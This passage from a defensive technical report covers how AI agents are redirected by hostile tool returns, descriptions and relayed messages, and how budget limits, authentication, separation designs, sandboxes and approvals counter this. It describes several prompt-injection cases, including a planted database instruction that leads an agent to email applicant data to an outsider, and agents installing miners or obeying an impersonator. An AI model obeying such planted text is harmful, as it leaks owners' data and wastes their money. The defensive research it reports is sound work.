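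A software company that charges customers a flat fee must also pay the provider for wasted tokens, even if it can show that a customer caused the waste. To recover the money, it would need to identify the customer and have terms that forbid such use. It would also have to show that the customer meant to cause the waste, which is hard when, as in OverServe, the customer's tool returned accurate information and the request was reasonable.

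An owner could instead make a claim against the operator of a malicious tool server. The owner would need the tool's outputs, its description at the time of the session and the provider's usage counts. A host that deletes old outputs to save tokens may destroy the best of this evidence unless it keeps a copy outside the model's context. Even with good records, few owners would pursue an anonymous operator over a session that cost $3.40.

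## Limits on calls, context and spending

Few owners will recover money from whoever redirected their agents, so stopping the waste early matters more than proving it afterwards. The model provider, the tool server and the host can each set a limit, but each has different information before the next charge.

### Why the host is the natural place

A model provider can count an account's tokens exactly and refuse further requests. But it usually doesn't know how much the owner meant to spend on a particular task, so it can't easily tell whether an agent's thirtieth call is part of a long audit or a loop. If it blocks the account, it also stops agents that nobody has redirected.

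A tool server can shorten its responses or refuse to answer more than a few calls, but its operator may be the attacker. Even an honest operator sees only the calls to their own server, so a loop that runs across three servers looks like light use on each.

The host has the user's request, the spending so far and any budget for the task. It also assembles the next input, so it can count the tokens before the owner pays for them. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the tests of padded tool returns described earlier, apply their limits after a tool replies and before the host sends the reply to the model. They argue that the provider's usage counts should inform the host's decision but cannot replace it. They also propose that companies set limits that users may tighten but not loosen.

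### Four limits on one session

Zhang and colleagues combined limits on total input, growth between turns, tool calls and cumulative cost. A turn is one model call and any tool calls it triggers. The researchers chose strict, moderate and relaxed settings for their experiments and advise companies to work out their own.

| What the host limits | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens in the session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
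| Input tokens in one turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Growth in input since the last turn | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| That growth divided by the first input | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Turns in a row with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls in one turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls in the session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Cost of the session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth rule looks for a sudden jump. If p_t is the number of input tokens in turn t, the growth is Δp_t = p_t − p_(t−1). At the moderate setting, the host stops the session if

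Δp_t > 10,000, or if both Δp_t / p₁ > 3 and Δp_t > 2,000

If the first input is 2,000 tokens, a return that adds 7,000 tokens stops the session because it adds 3.5 times the first input. If the first input is 500 tokens, a return that adds 1,900 does not stop the session, even though it adds 3.8 times the first input, because 1,900 is below the 2,000-token minimum. The minimum keeps ordinary returns from looking suspicious just because the first request was short.

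An attacker can avoid the growth rule by keeping each return small. Suppose a task starts with 2,000 input tokens and every turn adds 1,500, of which the model wrote 400 and a single tool returned 1,100. At the usual $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the session runs into the other three moderate limits as follows:

| Turn | Input tokens | Total input so far | Cost so far | Limit passed |
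|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | $0.008 | |
| 2 | 3,500 | 5,500 | $0.019 | |
| 3 | 5,000 | 10,500 | $0.033 | |
| 4 | 6,500 | 17,000 | $0.050 | |
| 5 | 8,000 | 25,000 | $0.070 | |
| 6 | 9,500 | 34,500 | $0.093 | Turns in a row with tool calls |
| 7 | 11,000 | 45,500 | $0.119 | Cost |
| 8 | 12,500 | 58,000 | $0.148 | Total input |

The limit on tool calls takes effect first. If the host had only the cost limit, the owner would pay 11.9 cents rather than 10, because the host would block further calls only after one had pushed spending past the limit.

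The order in which the limits act depends on the attack and the model's price. If the model wrote 3,000 tokens per turn, the cost limit would act first, in the third turn, when the session had cost 12.7 cents. On Mistral Small 4, by contrast, 50,000 input tokens cost less than a cent, so the other limits would nearly always act first.

### How well the limits stopped attacks

Zhang and colleagues first applied the limits to recorded sessions, without making new model calls. At each of the three settings, the limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks that had continued over several turns. The growth rule acted first in nearly every case. When the researchers removed that rule and tested one recording of each of the six attack types, five of the attacks lasted two to four turns longer and cost 4 to 15 times as much before another limit stopped them.

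A recording cannot show how an attacker would respond to the limits. The researchers partly addressed this by writing seven artificial sessions, most of which kept their growth below the threshold. One added 9,999 tokens per turn. The moderate limits stopped all seven, and none cost more than 10.5 cents.

In 25 live attack sessions, the limits were built into the host as middleware, software that sits between the agent and the provider. The middleware stopped 23 sessions before the next model call. The other two ended earlier because the provider refused an oversized request. In a separate live test with MCP tools, the limits blocked all 10 attacks and let all 20 harmless four-step tasks finish. The checks took about 0.03 milliseconds per session, a negligible delay.

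To measure false alarms, Zhang and colleagues ran 210 harmless scenarios on each of five models. The moderate growth rule would have stopped 2 of the 1,050 runs (0.19 per cent), both of which started with a very short input. This figure covers only the growth rule, and the runs averaged just over three turns, so they had little chance of reaching the other limits.

In one comparison, a simpler control, a fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens, did almost as well. It stopped the same six types of attack without a false alarm, but it acted after 4.7 turns on average, when the attacks had already reached 26 per cent of their full cost. A slightly adjusted growth rule acted after 2.3 turns, at 5 per cent of the full cost. An owner who wants to avoid a large bill could start with the ceiling and give up little protection.

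The thresholds do not suit every agent. In the Clawdrain tests, a normal request to OpenClaw involved 28,000 tokens of context, so the moderate limit of 20,000 tokens per turn could stop an agent that was working normally. The growth rule would also stop an agent that opened a legitimate 12,000-token log.

All of these results come from the team that designed both the attacks and the defence. The 41 recordings are variations on only six attack types. Zhang and colleagues released no code or data, citing the risk of misuse, so other researchers cannot repeat the tests exactly.

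### What the limits cost useful work

The moderate limit on tool calls was far too tight for longer jobs. Zhang and colleagues collected 60 completed runs of harmless tasks with 8 to 12 steps, and the limit would have stopped every run at the sixth turn. This result is a better warning about the full set of limits than the 0.19 per cent figure.

The researchers changed the host to enforce the limit on consecutive tool turns only when the retained history was also growing suspiciously. The new rule stopped none of the 60 tasks, but the researchers had used these tasks to design it, so this result is not an independent test. The cost limit still stopped seven tasks. The full set of limits still stopped all 41 recorded attacks.

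The new rule would be least useful against a tool like OverServe's status checker, which adds only a few tokens per turn. Other limits would still apply. If the first input had 3,000 tokens and each check added 100, the session would pass 50,000 total input tokens on the 14th call:

14 × 3,000 + 91 × 100 = 51,100 tokens

Even this crude total would have prevented most of the waste in OverServe's 200-call run.

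### Releasing money after verified progress

A fixed cost limit allows a stuck task to spend as much as a productive one. Zhang and colleagues instead tried raising the limit as a task progressed. Each task had ten milestones and started with a limit of 10 cents, which the host raised to 13 cents after seven milestones and 16 cents after all ten. The host checked the milestones itself and ignored any claim of progress from the model or a tool.

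They ran 24 tasks on Mistral Small 4 under each policy, with the other three limits switched off:

| | Fixed limit of $0.10 | Staged limit of up to $0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that succeeded | 13 | 22 |
| Tasks that the limit stopped too early | 9 | 0 |
| Average cost per session | 9.9 cents | 11.3 cents |

The difference is large, but the staged policy also had up to 60 per cent more money to spend. Zhang and colleagues did not test a fixed limit of 16 cents, which would probably have let about as many tasks succeed, since the staged limit stopped none early. The staged policy should help most when a session makes no progress, because the host then stops it at about 10 cents instead of 16. The size of that benefit is unknown because this comparison included no attacks.

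The order of the runs also affected the results. With the fixed limit, 4 of 12 tasks succeeded when its runs came first, and 9 of 12 when they came second and could use cheaper cached input. With the staged limit, 11 of 12 succeeded in either position. The gap between the two limits might therefore be smaller for a company with good caching.

Progress is also imperfect evidence that nobody has redirected the agent, because a session could pass every milestone and receive the full 16 cents while the agent also wastes money.

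### Who can verify progress?

The researchers had written the milestones and the exact answers in advance. An ordinary user who asks why sales fell last quarter supplies neither, so the host has nothing definite to check.

Some jobs leave evidence outside the conversation that a host can check, for example by running a program's tests or looking up whether a refund has gone through. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) bases a control system on such evidence. Before a task starts, the host loads a fixed plan of subtasks, each with its own permitted tools and a completion test that the agent cannot read. The host checks completion against the company's own records and does not accept a tool's message that the job is done. It then issues a completion certificate, which unlocks the next subtask.

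Each subtask receives a budget of tokens only once:

B = (1 + ε) · max(Ŷ, q₁)

Ŷ is an estimate of what a subtask needs, based on normal runs, q₁ is the most that its first model call could use, and ε is a safety margin. Retrying the subtask or renaming the agent brings no new budget. If the budget runs out, the agent can draw on a recovery pool that the whole task shares and nobody can refill.

Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated customer-service tasks with attack text or false errors added to the tool returns. Without an attack, agents on Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded in 76 per cent of tasks with or without the controls and used almost the same number of tokens. At the highest intensity of each attack, the results were less even:

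- A single oversized return raised use to 912,800 tokens without the controls. With them, it was 76.9 per cent lower, and the success rate was 3 percentage points lower.
- Padding in up to four returns raised use to 274,700 tokens without the controls and 212,800 with them. But success was 43 per cent with the controls and 57 per cent without.
- Repeated false errors made little difference to token use, which the controls cut by 5.1 per cent. Success rose from 43 to 48 per cent.

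The agent in the comparison had the same plan of subtasks but none of the new limits, so a simple cap on the length of tool returns might have achieved much of the 76.9 per cent saving without certificates or estimated budgets.

The recovery pool raised average success under the three attacks from between 21 and 31 per cent to between 55 and 64 per cent.

The system needs trustworthy records, a prepared plan and a set of normal runs for each kind of work. A company that processes thousands of similar refunds can supply these, but a user with an open-ended research question usually can't. The host could use another model to judge progress, but that model would read much of the same attacker-influenced text, which can include false measures of progress, as it did in LoopTrap. For open-ended work, it seems more dependable to pause the agent at a fixed limit and ask the user whether to continue,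 though this will sometimes interrupt a legitimate task.

### Reserving money before each call

Zhang's cost limit can overshoot by one call because it counts money already spent. Khan, who compiled the catalogue of overspending agents described in the previous section, built a budget that refuses a call in advance if it might cost too much. If B is the remaining budget and e a cautious estimate of the next call's cost, the program allows the call only when e ≤ B. It then sets e aside, makes the call and returns the unused part. After a call that really cost a, the new budget is

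B′ = B − e + (e − a) = B − a

With 12 cents left and an estimate of 15 cents, the program refuses the call, even if it would really have cost 4 cents.

Setting the money aside before a call matters when several agents work at once. Suppose $1.00 remains and two agents each request a call that costs $0.70. If both read the balance before either pays, both calls appear to fit the budget, but together they cost $1.40. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, therefore distinguishes a check, which only compares the request with the balance, from a reservation, which holds the amount until the real cost is known. It also charges each agent's use to the agents above it, so an orchestrator cannot exceed its limit by passing work to others.

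Khan wrote his program in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject code that copies a budget or uses it again after handing it to another agent. In a test with several agents, an unprotected shared counter overspent in all 30 runs. Khan's program never overspent, but neither did a Python counter with a lock, which lets only one agent change the balance at a time. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter worked just as well as Khan's program. The Rust version mainly protects against programmers forgetting the lock. Most of the projects in Khan's catalogue are written in Python, so few could use it directly.

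Khan's standard estimate reserves about four to six times the real cost of a call, so a program can refuse calls that its budget would cover. If each call costs 5 cents and the program reserves 25, it will refuse further calls when 20 cents remain, although that would pay for four more. An estimate that adjusts to past calls cut the typical reservation to about twice the real cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens first made the estimate almost exact but added roughly one to two seconds to every call.

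In 160 live tests, the program never exceeded its limit or refused a call it should have allowed. But Khan excludes reasoning models from this guarantee because some providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual output limit does not cover. OverThink attacks this reasoning, so an owner would also need the provider's own control on reasoning length.

### How rarely public code contains limits

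Zhang and colleagues collected code from 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and connection software up to the end of March 2026 and searched it for signs of limits on tokens, request rates, tool calls or spending. Only 71 repositories (1.9 per cent) had any. Of these, 67 had one kind of limit, four had two or three, and none had all four.

A manual check of 40 clear cases agreed with the automatic search every time. But the search covered servers and connection software, while Zhang and colleagues argue that the limits belong in the host. The result shows that an owner cannot rely on tool servers to enforce limits. It provides little evidence about how many hosts have them, and the search could not detect limits that a company sets outside the published code.

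### What providers and agent products offer now

The major model providers offer several kinds of spending control, some of which only send a warning. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which let requests continue, from hard limits, which make further requests fail. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, Mistral AI's *Usage limits* and Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* describe monthly caps.

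| Control | Applies to | Stops usage? | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, spend alert | Organisation or project | No | Sends a notification |
| OpenAI, hard limit | Organisation or project | Yes | Spending can slightly exceed the limit |
| Anthropic, standard cap | Organisation | Yes, until the next month | $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the customer's tier |
| Anthropic, customer's own limit | Organisation or workspace | Yes | A limit on the default workspace may miss some usage, including hosted agents |
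| Google, spend cap | Project | Yes, after about 10 minutes | The customer pays for usage during the delay |
| Mistral AI, spending limit | Workspace | Yes | Requests fail until the next billing period or an increase |

Google's delay matters little for one redirected agent. At one 5-cent call every ten seconds, it would add $3. A thief with a stolen key could add far more. At 1,650 requests per second, the rate in the May case that CrowdStrike described, and the 0.4 cents per request assumed there, ten minutes would cost

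1,650 × 600 × $0.004 = $3,960

Monthly caps also do little to control spending on a single task, because a redirected session that costs $3.40 is far below a $500 limit.

Limits on a single session are closer to what Zhang and colleagues propose. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide to Anthropic's hosted agents, recommends them for agents that work unattended, which might otherwise retry a failing test all night. A session pauses when it reaches its budget, and the owner can raise the limit. Anthropic counts tokens, web searches at $10 per thousand and running time at 8 cents per hour. It checks the total between model requests, so the last request can push it over the budget. The listed costs don't include payments to outside services, so an agent with a wallet needs a separate limit.

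Companies can also limit each employee's spending. Anthropic's *claude apps gateway spend limits* describes software that passes many developers' requests through one account. It can block a developer who reaches a daily, weekly or monthly cap, and Claude Code warns developers at 75 and 95 per cent of the cap. But if the gateway cannot reach its spending database, it lets requests through by default. An owner who would rather block requests than risk overspending has to change that setting.

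A spending limit can be much weaker than its name suggests. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, the budget covers only the current call. According to Anthropic, earlier spending in a resumed session does not count, and clearing the conversation resets the budget. A program that resumes a session 20 times with a $1 budget each time could spend about $20. LinuxJedi points out in *when the docs fall short investigating claude codes budget cap* that Claude Code's own dollar limit works only when a script runs the program, not in an ordinary interactive session.

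Docker, whose software many developers use to run programs in containers, lets them limit an agent's cost, tokens and working time for a whole run. They can also give particular agents their own budgets. None of these limits applies until somebody sets it.

Providers can also change how a spending limit works. In *openai projects*, Willison quoted an OpenAI notice that requests above a project's monthly cap would fail. A user in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* quoted a different description, under which the monthly budget only triggered alerts and requests continued. OpenAI now offers both alerts and a hard limit, and customers who want requests to stop must switch on the hard limit.

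## Limits on what an agent obeys, runs and reaches

A budget stops an agent that makes too many calls, but some harmful actions take only one. Suppose hostile text persuades an agent to install a mining program, in a call with 5,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens. At the usual $2 and $10 per million, the call costs

5,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 + 100 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.011

This is about a ninth of the moderate 10-cent session limit. The miner in the earlier example then costs the owner $4.80 a day in machine time, which a token budget does not include, and an email to the wrong person adds nothing to the bill.

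To prevent such actions, an owner has to control whose instructions the agent follows, what it can do after reading a stranger's text, what its programs can use and where they can connect.

### Checking who sent a message

In the live test of OpenClaw agents, a researcher changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner, and the agent deleted its own configuration files at his request. The host could have prevented this by checking the sender's account number and refusing owner-only commands from any account but the owner's. This rule combines authentication (checking who sent a message) with authorisation (checking what that sender may ask for).

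Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July specification, lets a server that agents reach over the web require an access token, but doesn't oblige it to. An access token is a digital pass, unrelated to the text tokens that users are billed for. A server that uses these passes must accept only those meant for it and must not forward them. A malicious server therefore can't use a pass it receives to enter the user's account on another server that follows the rules. A pass can also be limited to one kind of action. An agent whose pass covers only reading files can't change them, even if it tries to obey a hostile instruction to do so.

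Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the July revision mostly clarified established practice. For example, clients must now check the issuer of a login response whenever the response names one.

Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026), an article by a software vendor, cites a May 2026 survey whose first author is another Zhou. The survey found 7,973 live remote servers, of which 40.55 per cent offered tools without authentication. Strangers can use those tools at the server owner's expense, but the lack of authentication alone does not endanger an agent that connects to such a server.

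A login also doesn't prove that a server is honest. Shen and colleagues point out that MCP does not require clients and servers to prove their identities to each other. They also describe a 2025 flaw in mcp-remote, a connection program, that let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine by supplying a specially written address during the login.

Agent2Agent (A2A) has stricter rules. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes A2A as an open standard that lets independent agents communicate without having to reveal their internal workings. AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, notes on the current version 1.0, quotes a requirement that servers authenticate every incoming request.

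Each A2A agent also publishes a card listing its address and abilities, and it can sign this card. A client that checks signatures would notice if an attacker copied a trusted agent's card and changed only the address. But Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, stresses that a valid signature proves only that nobody has altered the card. The client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it. A signed card can also carry a hostile instruction, because its descriptions enter the client's model.

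These checks make agents somewhat less convenient to use. Someone has to manage the keys and permissions, and an agent that rejects unknown senders can't help a new business partner until its owner approves that partner.

They also can't show who wrote the sentences in a message. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, demonstrated this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a Slack message to Julie summarizing job applicants, but the researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent returned this instruction, and the orchestrator included it in its request to the notification agent, which sent both the Slack message and the email.

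Every sender was genuine and was allowed to send its message, so authentication would not have stopped the attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another. The false error reports in control-flow hijacking pass identity checks in the same way.

### Separating the reader from the actor

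A safer design prevents the text from choosing the agent's actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with current models, so each design limits what the agent can do.

Their "map-reduce" design suits web research. Suppose a user wants to know which of three printers to buy and asks the agent to email the answer to a colleague. The agent has to read ten reviews of each printer, and any of the 30 pages may be hostile. The work proceeds as follows:

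1. Before anything opens a page, the main model chooses what to look for, such as reliability, noise and running costs.
2. The host gives each page to a separate model call that has no tools. This reader must return a score of −1, 0 or 1 for each category.
3. An ordinary program rejects any other answer and averages the scores for each printer.
4. The main model reads only the averages and writes a recommendation, which the host sends to the colleague the user named.

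A hostile page can falsify only its own scores. If the other nine reviews of a printer average 0 for reliability, a page that scores 1 instead of −1 moves the average from −0.1 to 0.1. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observe that an attacker could have the same effect by posting a favourable review. The page can't add a tool call, a link or a recipient, because the reader has no tools and can return only numbers.

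This design can also lower the bill. With 5,000 tokens per page and 500 tokens of instructions, the readers process 165,000 tokens, or 33 cents' worth. An agent that opened the pages one at a time in a single conversation, starting with an input of 1,000 tokens, would need 31 model calls:

31 × 1,000 + 465 × 5,000 = 2,356,000 tokens

That costs $4.71 without caching. A hostile page could still make its reader reason at length, so each call needs an output limit.

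Fixing the categories in advance makes the agent less useful. If several pages report that a printer has caught fire, the reader has no category for it. The agent also can't follow a reviewer's link to a better test.

Other designs give the agent more freedom but carry more risk. In "plan-then-execute", the model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If the task is to email today's schedule to the user's boss, a hostile calendar entry can't add a second email, but it can change the text of the first. The "dual LLM" design uses a privileged model that directs the tools without reading untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) applies a similar split to email. One agent reads the messages and passes a summary in a fixed format to another agent, which can send replies.

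### What separation costs in tests

In CaMeL, a well-known system of this kind introduced in 2025, a privileged model writes the whole task as a program before any untrusted text arrives. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and can block forbidden uses of it.

Most of the tests use AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with hostile text in the tool results. In *Twin Agent* (2026), the CaMeL defence lowered the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 41.5 per cent to zero, but also lowered the share of tasks completed from 61.9 to 30.9 per cent.

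A filter that looks for hostile text can leave the agent more useful. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared several defences on newly written attacks, which succeeded in 17.5 per cent of cases without a defence:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptArmor, a filter | 7.5% | 90% |
| DeBERTa, a filter | 7.5% | 40% |

All these rates are multiples of 2.5 per cent, which suggests that there were about 40 cases. If so, CaMeL and PromptArmor differ by only two attacks in security, but by 25 completed tasks.

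A filter may do worse when attackers adapt to it. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard blocked every prepared attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro but reduced task completion by 35.1 percentage points. Attacks generated against the filter still succeeded in 8.2 per cent of cases. Users can also take the simple precaution of making precise requests. On banking tasks with an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded in 66.7 per cent of cases when the user left the choice of action to the agent, but in 13.9 per cent when the request was fully specified.

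Separation works less well against false information. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested text that imitates the marks that separate pieces of data, so that the quarantined model extracts the wrong value. CaMeL, when used without its additional rules on how data may be used, reduced the success rate of these attacks from 49.1 to 25.0 per cent. Ordinary hostile instructions succeeded only 0.2 per cent of the time even without a defence, so a test of those alone would have missed most of the danger.

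CaMeL also treats tool descriptions as trusted when it writes its program. An attack that hides an instruction in a tool description, like those in MCPTox, could therefore corrupt the program from the start.

### Keeping instructions and data apart between agents

In Peters-Gill's job-applicant example, each agent was already running CaMeL. The planted text couldn't change the orchestrator's own plan, but the orchestrator included it in a request to the next agent, which treated the request as its user's words.

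Peters-Gill and colleagues show that this weakness is general. They assume that agents can pass on what their tools return, and that one tool returns untrusted text. If the agent with that tool has an agent below it, some user request will make it pass the text down as an instruction. If it has an agent above it, it can return the text to the higher agent, and some request will make the higher agent send the text back down as an instruction. Protecting each agent separately is therefore not enough.

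Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each request into an instruction and a set of named values. The instruction may not contain anything derived from a tool return. The receiving agent's planning model can use the values by name but can't read them. The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with 949 attacks per model:

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
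|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On average, attack success fell from 12.9 per cent to 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and to zero with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL stopped only about nine more attacks out of 4,745, all of them boundary laundering. The two older models with high rates account for most of the average. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without either defence, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

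On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the program could not add a step when a result showed that it needed one.

The guarantee covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes requests from one other agent, so it doesn't extend to the shared channels and memories through which some attacks spread. Untrusted data can also determine which of the program's existing steps run. If the program repeats a check until a directory has synchronised, a tool like OverServe's can keep it running, so the loop still needs a limit.

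### Limiting what programs can use

If an agent runs hostile code, a sandbox can limit the damage. The owner can set a maximum for processor use, memory, disk space, running time and the number of running programs. The two background programs that Ash started would have stopped when the sandbox closed. The downloads that filled a disk in Luo's tests would not have accumulated if the host had deleted each session's files.

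Time limits make mining almost worthless. Suppose the server in the mining example gives each task a quarter of its processor for at most ten minutes, which is 1/144 of a day. A miner that ran for the whole task would cost the owner

$4.80 / (4 × 144) = $0.008

and earn the attacker about a twentieth of a cent. The attacker would have to get the miner started again in every new task, although a malicious skill that the user had installed could do this for him.

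Ten minutes is still enough time to send a stolen file or delete a database through a connection the sandbox allows. A sandbox also doesn't stop padded tool returns or hidden questions for the model, because neither needs to run a program inside it.

How much usefulness an agent loses under such limits depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a sandbox for an agent that analyses databases with Python code. They expect no loss of usefulness, though the code could still reveal private data through its results. A programming agent would lose more, because it might need half an hour to build a large program or have to leave a test server running while the user tries it.

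### Limiting where programs can connect

Egress control limits which outside addresses a program may contact. With a list of permitted addresses, the owner can cut a miner off from its pool and stop a hijacked machine from connecting to the attacker. The list works even if nobody recognises the program as hostile. The owner should enforce it outside the machine where the code runs, because a hostile program with enough permissions could change the rules on its own machine. ROME's traffic set off alerts in a firewall of this kind.

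The list can't restrict what a program sends to a permitted address. In LeechHijack, the attacker's server has to be on the list for the tool to work. An email to a stranger goes through the same mail service as an email to a colleague, so the host has to check the recipient before it carries out the tool call. It can check payees the same way.

Permitted sites also need protection from floods. If the owner limits each machine to two requests per second, an attacker would need 2,500 machines to reach the 5,000 requests per second reported for the crawler flaw.

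A short list of allowed destinations suits an agent that processes refunds through three company systems, but an agent doing web research needs sites that nobody can list in advance. Its owner can let a separate service fetch pages from anywhere while giving the machine that runs code almost no network access. A hostile instruction could still make the agent leak private text by putting it in the web address it requests. The fetching service could refuse any address that did not come from the user or a search result, but then the agent could not follow links.

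### Asking a person

An owner can also require a person's approval for some actions. This works best when the danger is visible in the request, as with a $5,000 payment to an unknown account or an email to an unfamiliar address. The person can then recognise the danger without knowing how the agent was misled.

Technical requests are harder to judge. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that many users can't interpret the commands an agent wants to run, and an attacker can make a harmful command look innocent. A programming agent could add a reference to a malicious package in its code without asking to download it, and the user would install the package later to fix an error. Hidden characters in an email can also leak private data without a careful reader noticing.

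Frequent requests make approval less reliable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Shen and colleagues list "consent fatigue" among the threats to MCP. Suppose an agent runs 20 sessions a day with 30 tool calls each. If it asks about every call and each answer takes ten seconds, the user spends

20 × 30 × 10 = 6,000 seconds

or 100 minutes a day on approvals. Few people would read the 600th request as carefully as the first. If the agent asks only about new recipients, payments and software installations, there might be six requests a day, which would take one minute.

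Repeated attempts also favour the attacker. If a person rejects a harmful request with probability q, and the agent makes it k times, the chance that the person approves it at least once is

1 − qᵏ

With q at 0.9 and k at 10, this is 65 per cent. The formula treats each decision as independent, but a person who has just refused might be more alert the next time, or might give in to make the requests stop. The host can avoid the problem by ending the session after a refusal.

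The host should also show the actual recipient, amount or command, because a misled agent may describe its action misleadingly. When several agents work together, the approval request may reach the person through an orchestrator that lacks the reason another agent made it. A2A lets an agent pause a task and pass a request for approval up the chain. According to Ghumare, the pause itself authorises nothing, and an agent must not treat a credential it receives for one request as valid for later ones. Requiring approval also causes delays, since a task that runs overnight may wait until morning for an answer.

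### Which measures address which attacks

Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend a first line of defence and a fallback for each attack on MCP. They find that existing defences concentrate on the tools and leave gaps in the host, the network connection and the supply of tool packages. The table includes the budget limits from the previous section. Many of the pairings of attack and defence are based on how the attack works rather than on a direct test.

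| Form of redirection | Measures that address it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A tool server pads its returns or prompts further calls | Limits on return length, calls and cost | Waste below the limits |
| A truthful tool keeps reporting unfinished work | Limit on calls; a fixed target for completion | Repeated checks up to the limit |
| A web page or skill prompts long hidden reasoning | Limits on reasoning and output | Extra reasoning below the limits |
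| A tool description steers the agent or changes a value | Review of descriptions, with a new review after any change; host checks on recipients and payees | Wording that reviewers miss |
| A tool gives the agent hidden questions | A plan fixed before the tool replies; review of session records | Answers sent back through planned calls |
| A stranger poses as the owner | Authentication; separate permissions for each sender | Requests from a stolen account |
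| A genuine agent relays a false error or hostile instruction | Separate channels for instructions and data; a sandbox for code | False data that the agent believes |
| A message copies itself from agent to agent | Separate channels; a rule that only the owner may add scheduled tasks | Copies in shared files and memories |
| An agent installs a miner | Sandbox time limits; list of permitted addresses | Short runs that use a permitted address |
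| An agent visits or floods a site for an outsider | List of permitted addresses; limit on request rate | Visits to permitted sites |
| An agent sends a message or payment to the wrong party | Host checks on recipients and payees; approval for new ones | False content sent to the right person |
| A customer fills the agent's memory or disk | Sandbox limits for each session; deletion of files afterwards | Failure of the customer's own session |
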